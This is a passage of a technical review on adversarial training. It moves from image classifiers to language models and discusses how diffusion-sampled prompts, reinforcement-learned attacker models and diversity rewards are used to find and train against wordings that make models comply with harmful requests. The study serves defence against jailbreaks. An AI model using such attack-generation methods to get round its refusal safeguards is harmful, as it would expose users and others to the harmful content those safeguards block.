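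They also found that unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution can improve robustness. Such images hardly cover the true data distribution, so part of the benefit of extra data must have another cause, such as a smoother network or a reduction in robust overfitting.

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) observed that ordinary sampling from diffusion models produces mainly images from dense regions. They changed the sampling procedure to steer it towards low-density regions while keeping the images realistic. Their checks indicated that the model generates new images there instead of repeating rare training images. In *Don't Play Favorites*, Um, Lee and Ye (2023) also found that standard diffusion sampling is biased towards common kinds of images, and developed another way to guide it towards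 rare ones.

These two studies are about image generation, and no one seems to have published an experiment that trains a classifier adversarially on images from such a sampler and reports robust accuracy separately for isolated test images. A useful control would be to train on the same number of ordinarily sampled images, because any large set of extra images might reduce overfitting.

### More samples and more weight

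Removing hard images can improve robustness, and so can adding millions of new images. A new image adds information that training can't get by giving more weight to an existing image of the same kind. The two results seem to conflict if we ignore this difference and treat both as changes in how much training relies on sparse regions.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 coordinates, training on 25 different samples rather than one raised robust accuracy from almost 0% to almost 100%. Repeating the first sample 25 times would not change the classifier, because its weights are the average of its samples.

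Extra weight on a rare example can even harm a neural network. With only one picture of an unusual plate, the network cannot separate the features of plates in general from the details of that picture, and a larger weight pushes it harder to fit both. In Lee and Chung's model, this pressure makes the student memorise noise. Pictures of a second and third plate with different backgrounds would help distinguish the shared features from the accidental ones.

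Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Each rare kind of image is effectively a separate classification task with one or a few training examples, far too few for robust learning, and fitting those examples perfectly does not add more data. Removing them can therefore improve performance on common images without making it much worse on rare ones, where robust accuracy was already low.

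This account fits the experiments, but it does not establish what caused the original weakness. Some hard images may be rare views of an object, which would become easy to protect with more examples. Others may be ambiguous or show too little detail, and would remain vulnerable even with thousands of similar images. The experiments that remove or reweight images do not separate these groups, and the studies that add data report averages over the whole test set.

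## Diversity and coverage in adversarial training of language models

Developers use adversarial training to make large language models refuse harmful requests regardless of wording. As with images, they can add new training inputs or search for harder versions of existing ones. But text has no equivalent of the 8/255 budget, because replacing one token (a word or part of a word) can leave a prompt's meaning unchanged or reverse it.

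Adversarial training of language models uses two kinds of perturbation. The first is a rewritten prompt. Finding one usually requires testing many candidates, which takes a lot of computation inside a training loop, according to *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026). The second is a shift in the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model converts its tokens into. Gradients can guide the search for a shift, as in PGD, but the shifted embeddings need not correspond to any real text.

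The goal also differs from that of an image classifier, which should keep its label when an image changes slightly. A language model should avoid harmful content whatever the prompt, so coverage becomes the share of the distribution of harmful requests, in all their possible wordings, that training protects against. Because a model writes its answer token by token, training may also have to cover partial answers. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* describes teaching a model to correct unsafe answers it has already begun under attack.

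### Distributional adversarial training

A model can resist heavily optimised attacks and still comply when someone rewords a harmful request. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training sets that cover too little of natural language. They propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which samples new prompts to widen that coverage. The similarly named ADT instead learns a distribution of perturbations around each image.

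An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together, so it can keep a harmful answer fixed and fill in a prompt that might precede it. For each harmful behaviour in their training data, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that worked best. This gave 1,600 prompts. Training then minimises

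$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p^{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big\{\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big\}\Big]+\lambda R_\theta$$

Here $y$ is the harmful answer, $x$ a sampled prompt, $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a refusal and δ the shift in the embeddings. The term $R_\theta$ penalises changes in the model's behaviour on harmless requests. If the harmful answer has a probability of 1% and the refusal 50%, the difference in braces is −3.9. A shift that changes these probabilities to 20% and 10% raises the difference to 0.7. Hu and colleagues set no effective limit on the size of δ, so only the number of search steps (20 or 40) restricts it.

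The table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B for 100 harmful behaviours from a separate benchmark. MixAT is an earlier method that combines rewritten prompts with embedding shifts.

| Attack | Original model | Embedding shifts only | MixAT | Sampled prompts only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a diffusion model | 98% | 88% | 77% | 23% | 32% |
| Strongest of four other attacks | 99% | 13% | 4% | 88% | 8% |
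| Any of the five attacks | 100% | 88% | 77% | 88% | 36% |

Sampled prompts and embedding shifts protect against different attacks. Training with embedding shifts of unlimited size around a fixed set of prompts still left the language model vulnerable to prompts from the diffusion model. This supports the view that a stronger inner maximisation cannot replace coverage.

However, almost all of DAT's advantage over MixAT comes from the attack that uses the same sampling method as DAT's training data. MixAT did slightly better on three of the other four attacks. One of these, PAIR, uses a separate language model to rewrite the prompt, so it is a more independent test of rewording. It succeeded on 8% of the behaviours against DAT and 3% against MixAT. On a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 0% and 2%. Prompts from the diffusion model also succeeded against other language models more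 often than prompts from two competing attacks, which suggests that they capture something general about harmful requests. DAT also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that look suspicious (46.4% instead of 66.0%), as did training with embedding shifts alone.

### Likely prompts and sparse regions

Hu and colleagues also compared training on the 16 best of the 1,000 sampled prompts per behaviour with training on the 16 worst. They compared the resulting models at equal compliance, where the models answered the same share of harmless requests. They measured robustness as the share of behaviours for which the diffusion attack failed.

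| Training prompts per behaviour | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 16 high-likelihood prompts | 78% |
| 1 high-likelihood prompt | 46% |
| 16 low-likelihood prompts | 39% |

It would be easy to read this as evidence that prompts from sparse regions are useless for training. But "low likelihood" here means that a prompt is unlikely to draw the harmful answer, even from an undefended model. It does not mean that people rarely write such a prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

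$$q(x\mid y)=\frac{q(x)\,q(y\mid x)}{q(y)}$$

The left side is the probability of prompt $x$ given that the answer was $y$. It can be low because the prompt is rare (small $q(x)$) or because it seldom leads to that answer (small $q(y\mid x)$). Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a certain wording and produces the harmful answer 1% of the time, while another wording occurs once in 100,000 prompts and always produces it. Both have the same $q(x\mid y)$, but the selection would keep the rare wording and discard the common one.

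The low-likelihood prompts are therefore more like random noise in image training than like images from a sparse region. The comparison shows that training prompts have to be effective, but it does not test whether rare prompts need more protection, because a rare but effective prompt would count as high-likelihood.

The effect of adding different prompts is better evidence about coverage. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. They kept the number of weight updates equal across models, so longer training does not explain the gain. As with images, though, they report an average, which doesn't show whether robustness improved on unusual requests.

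Their theorem has the same limitation. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the average robust loss on the true distribution differs from that on the diffusion model's distribution by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It is unrelated to the perturbation budget. A generator could omit a kind of request that makes up 1% of the distribution, and the distance could still be only 0.01.

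The theorem also applies to all the prompts the diffusion model generates, but training uses only the best 16 in 1,000. Even if the generator were perfect, keeping only the top 1.6% of its distribution would give a distance of 0.984. The bound would then be $1.97M$, barely below the largest possible difference, $2M$.

### Attackers that lose variety

Another approach trains one language model to write attacks and a second to resist them. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker makes several attempts at the same request, and a third model scores the results. In its basic form, GRPO gives attempt $i$ the advantage

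$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the successes have an advantage of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. These values are the same whether the two successes use one strategy or two, so the attacker gains nothing from finding a second strategy.

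In these experiments, the attacker converged on a narrow set of strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this with two methods that control the entropy of the attacker's choice of next token. When entropy in the opening tokens falls too low, the first method adds a reward for it. The second rescales the training signal for each token to keep entropy steady. The researchers generated eight attacks per test request.

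| | No entropy control | Entropy reward | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between sentence embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The entropy reward made the wording more varied, but the researchers read the attacks and found much the same strategies. A slightly larger entropy reward made the attacker's text incoherent. A choice among four equally likely synonyms adds 1.39 nats to the entropy at that position without changing the strategy. ADT's entropy term has a similar weakness.

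Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a narrow range of training attacks may explain gaps in the defender's robustness. Their best defender complied with only 4.7% of harmful requests on one benchmark but 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks unlike its training attacks. They did not test this explanation by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the loss of variety with the same attacker model, Qwen2.5 14B, and a different defender. Tava measured within-input diversity, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 attacker updates, three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial diversity, while the success rate of first attempts had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Part of the decline occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks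 tend to have embeddings that are closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the three runs had kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their initial diversity.

An automatic classifier sorted successful attacks into seven strategy families. The mix became clearly narrower near the end of one run but not in the other two, while embedding distance fell by about the same amount in all three, so embedding distance can't be used to measure variety of strategy. Tava decided when to stop training after seeing intermediate results, which may make the estimates look more certain than they are.

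The defender's learning does not seem to cause the attacker's loss of diversity. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker facing a frozen defender kept 50% of its diversity after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the defender also learned. Attacks similar to earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those similar to earlier failures, so a reward for success alone favours repetition. However, each condition had only one run. In the three earlier runs with a learning defender, diversity first fell below 75% by the 10th to 12th update, so the 89% may be unusually high.

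In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) increase the variety of attacks by periodically retraining the target model on those found so far. This lowers the reward for repeating them and pushes the attacker towards other weaknesses. They report wide coverage, and they also report that earlier methods with explicit diversity objectives often collapsed.

Not every study finds a decline. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training raised attack diversity by 4.1%, from 0.832 to 0.866, measured with sentence embeddings. Tava's within-request distances started at about 0.23. The encoders differ, but the gap may mean that the self-play figures compare attacks on different requests, which stay far apart even if the attacker uses the same strategy throughout. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust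 LLM Alignment* (2025) also claims more varied attacks, but supports this with examples instead of a measurement.

### Rewards for covering more strategies

If entropy acts on wording, a reward for variety has to compare strategies. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, divide attacks into a grid of 120 cells, from 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack. An archive stores earlier successful attacks. A new attack $x$ earns a reward for making the archive more even:

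$$R(x)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{H(\mathcal A\cup\{x\})-H(\mathcal A)}{\max_b\,[H(\mathcal A\cup\{x_b\})-H(\mathcal A)]}\Big)$$

$H(\mathcal A)$ is the entropy of the archive's distribution over cells, and $x_b$ is a hypothetical attack in cell $b$. If three cells hold 5, 3 and 2 attacks, a new attack scores 0 in the first, 0.17 in the second and 1 in the third.

Over the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC, an earlier method without this reward. Entropy hardly differed, at 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to an even spread over about 32 and 29 cells. DACE's attacker therefore visited many more cells but still concentrated on a few. The attacks were also labelled differently, since DACE's attacker declared its own cell while the researchers labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

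DACE provides the most direct evidence that varied attack strategies help the defender. Adding the coverage reward to an otherwise identical system lowered attack success on a standard benchmark from 15.0% to 6.8%. But each figure comes from a single run. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their own training three times, results on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of at least 5.4 points, so the 8.2-point difference could be partly due to chance. With a larger defender, the full DACE method and MAGIC performed almost equally on this benchmark (7.5% and 7.6%), though DACE did better on six other tests that used automated attacks or unaltered requests.

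*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also stores attacks by type and reports higher coverage than two other ways of training an attacker. Higher coverage does not by itself show that a defender trained on these attacks would be more robust.

### Links between training samples

None of these methods couples perturbations as feature scattering does. DAT searches for each prompt's embedding shift separately. GRPO compares several attempts at the same request, not attacks on different requests. DACE comes closest because its reward for an attack depends on earlier attacks in the archive, including those on other requests. But the archive affects later attacks only through the attacker's weights. Once these weights are fixed, the attacker writes each prompt from the corresponding request alone, much as ATLD perturbs each image through a fixed discriminator.

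*SemRoDe* links texts only after the search for perturbations. No published method seems to perturb a batch of prompts jointly. Shifting embeddings would make this possible, since the shifts are continuous, like changes to pixels. But without a limit on the size of the shifts, a search that rewards distance from the other prompts could move the embeddings far from any that real text produces.
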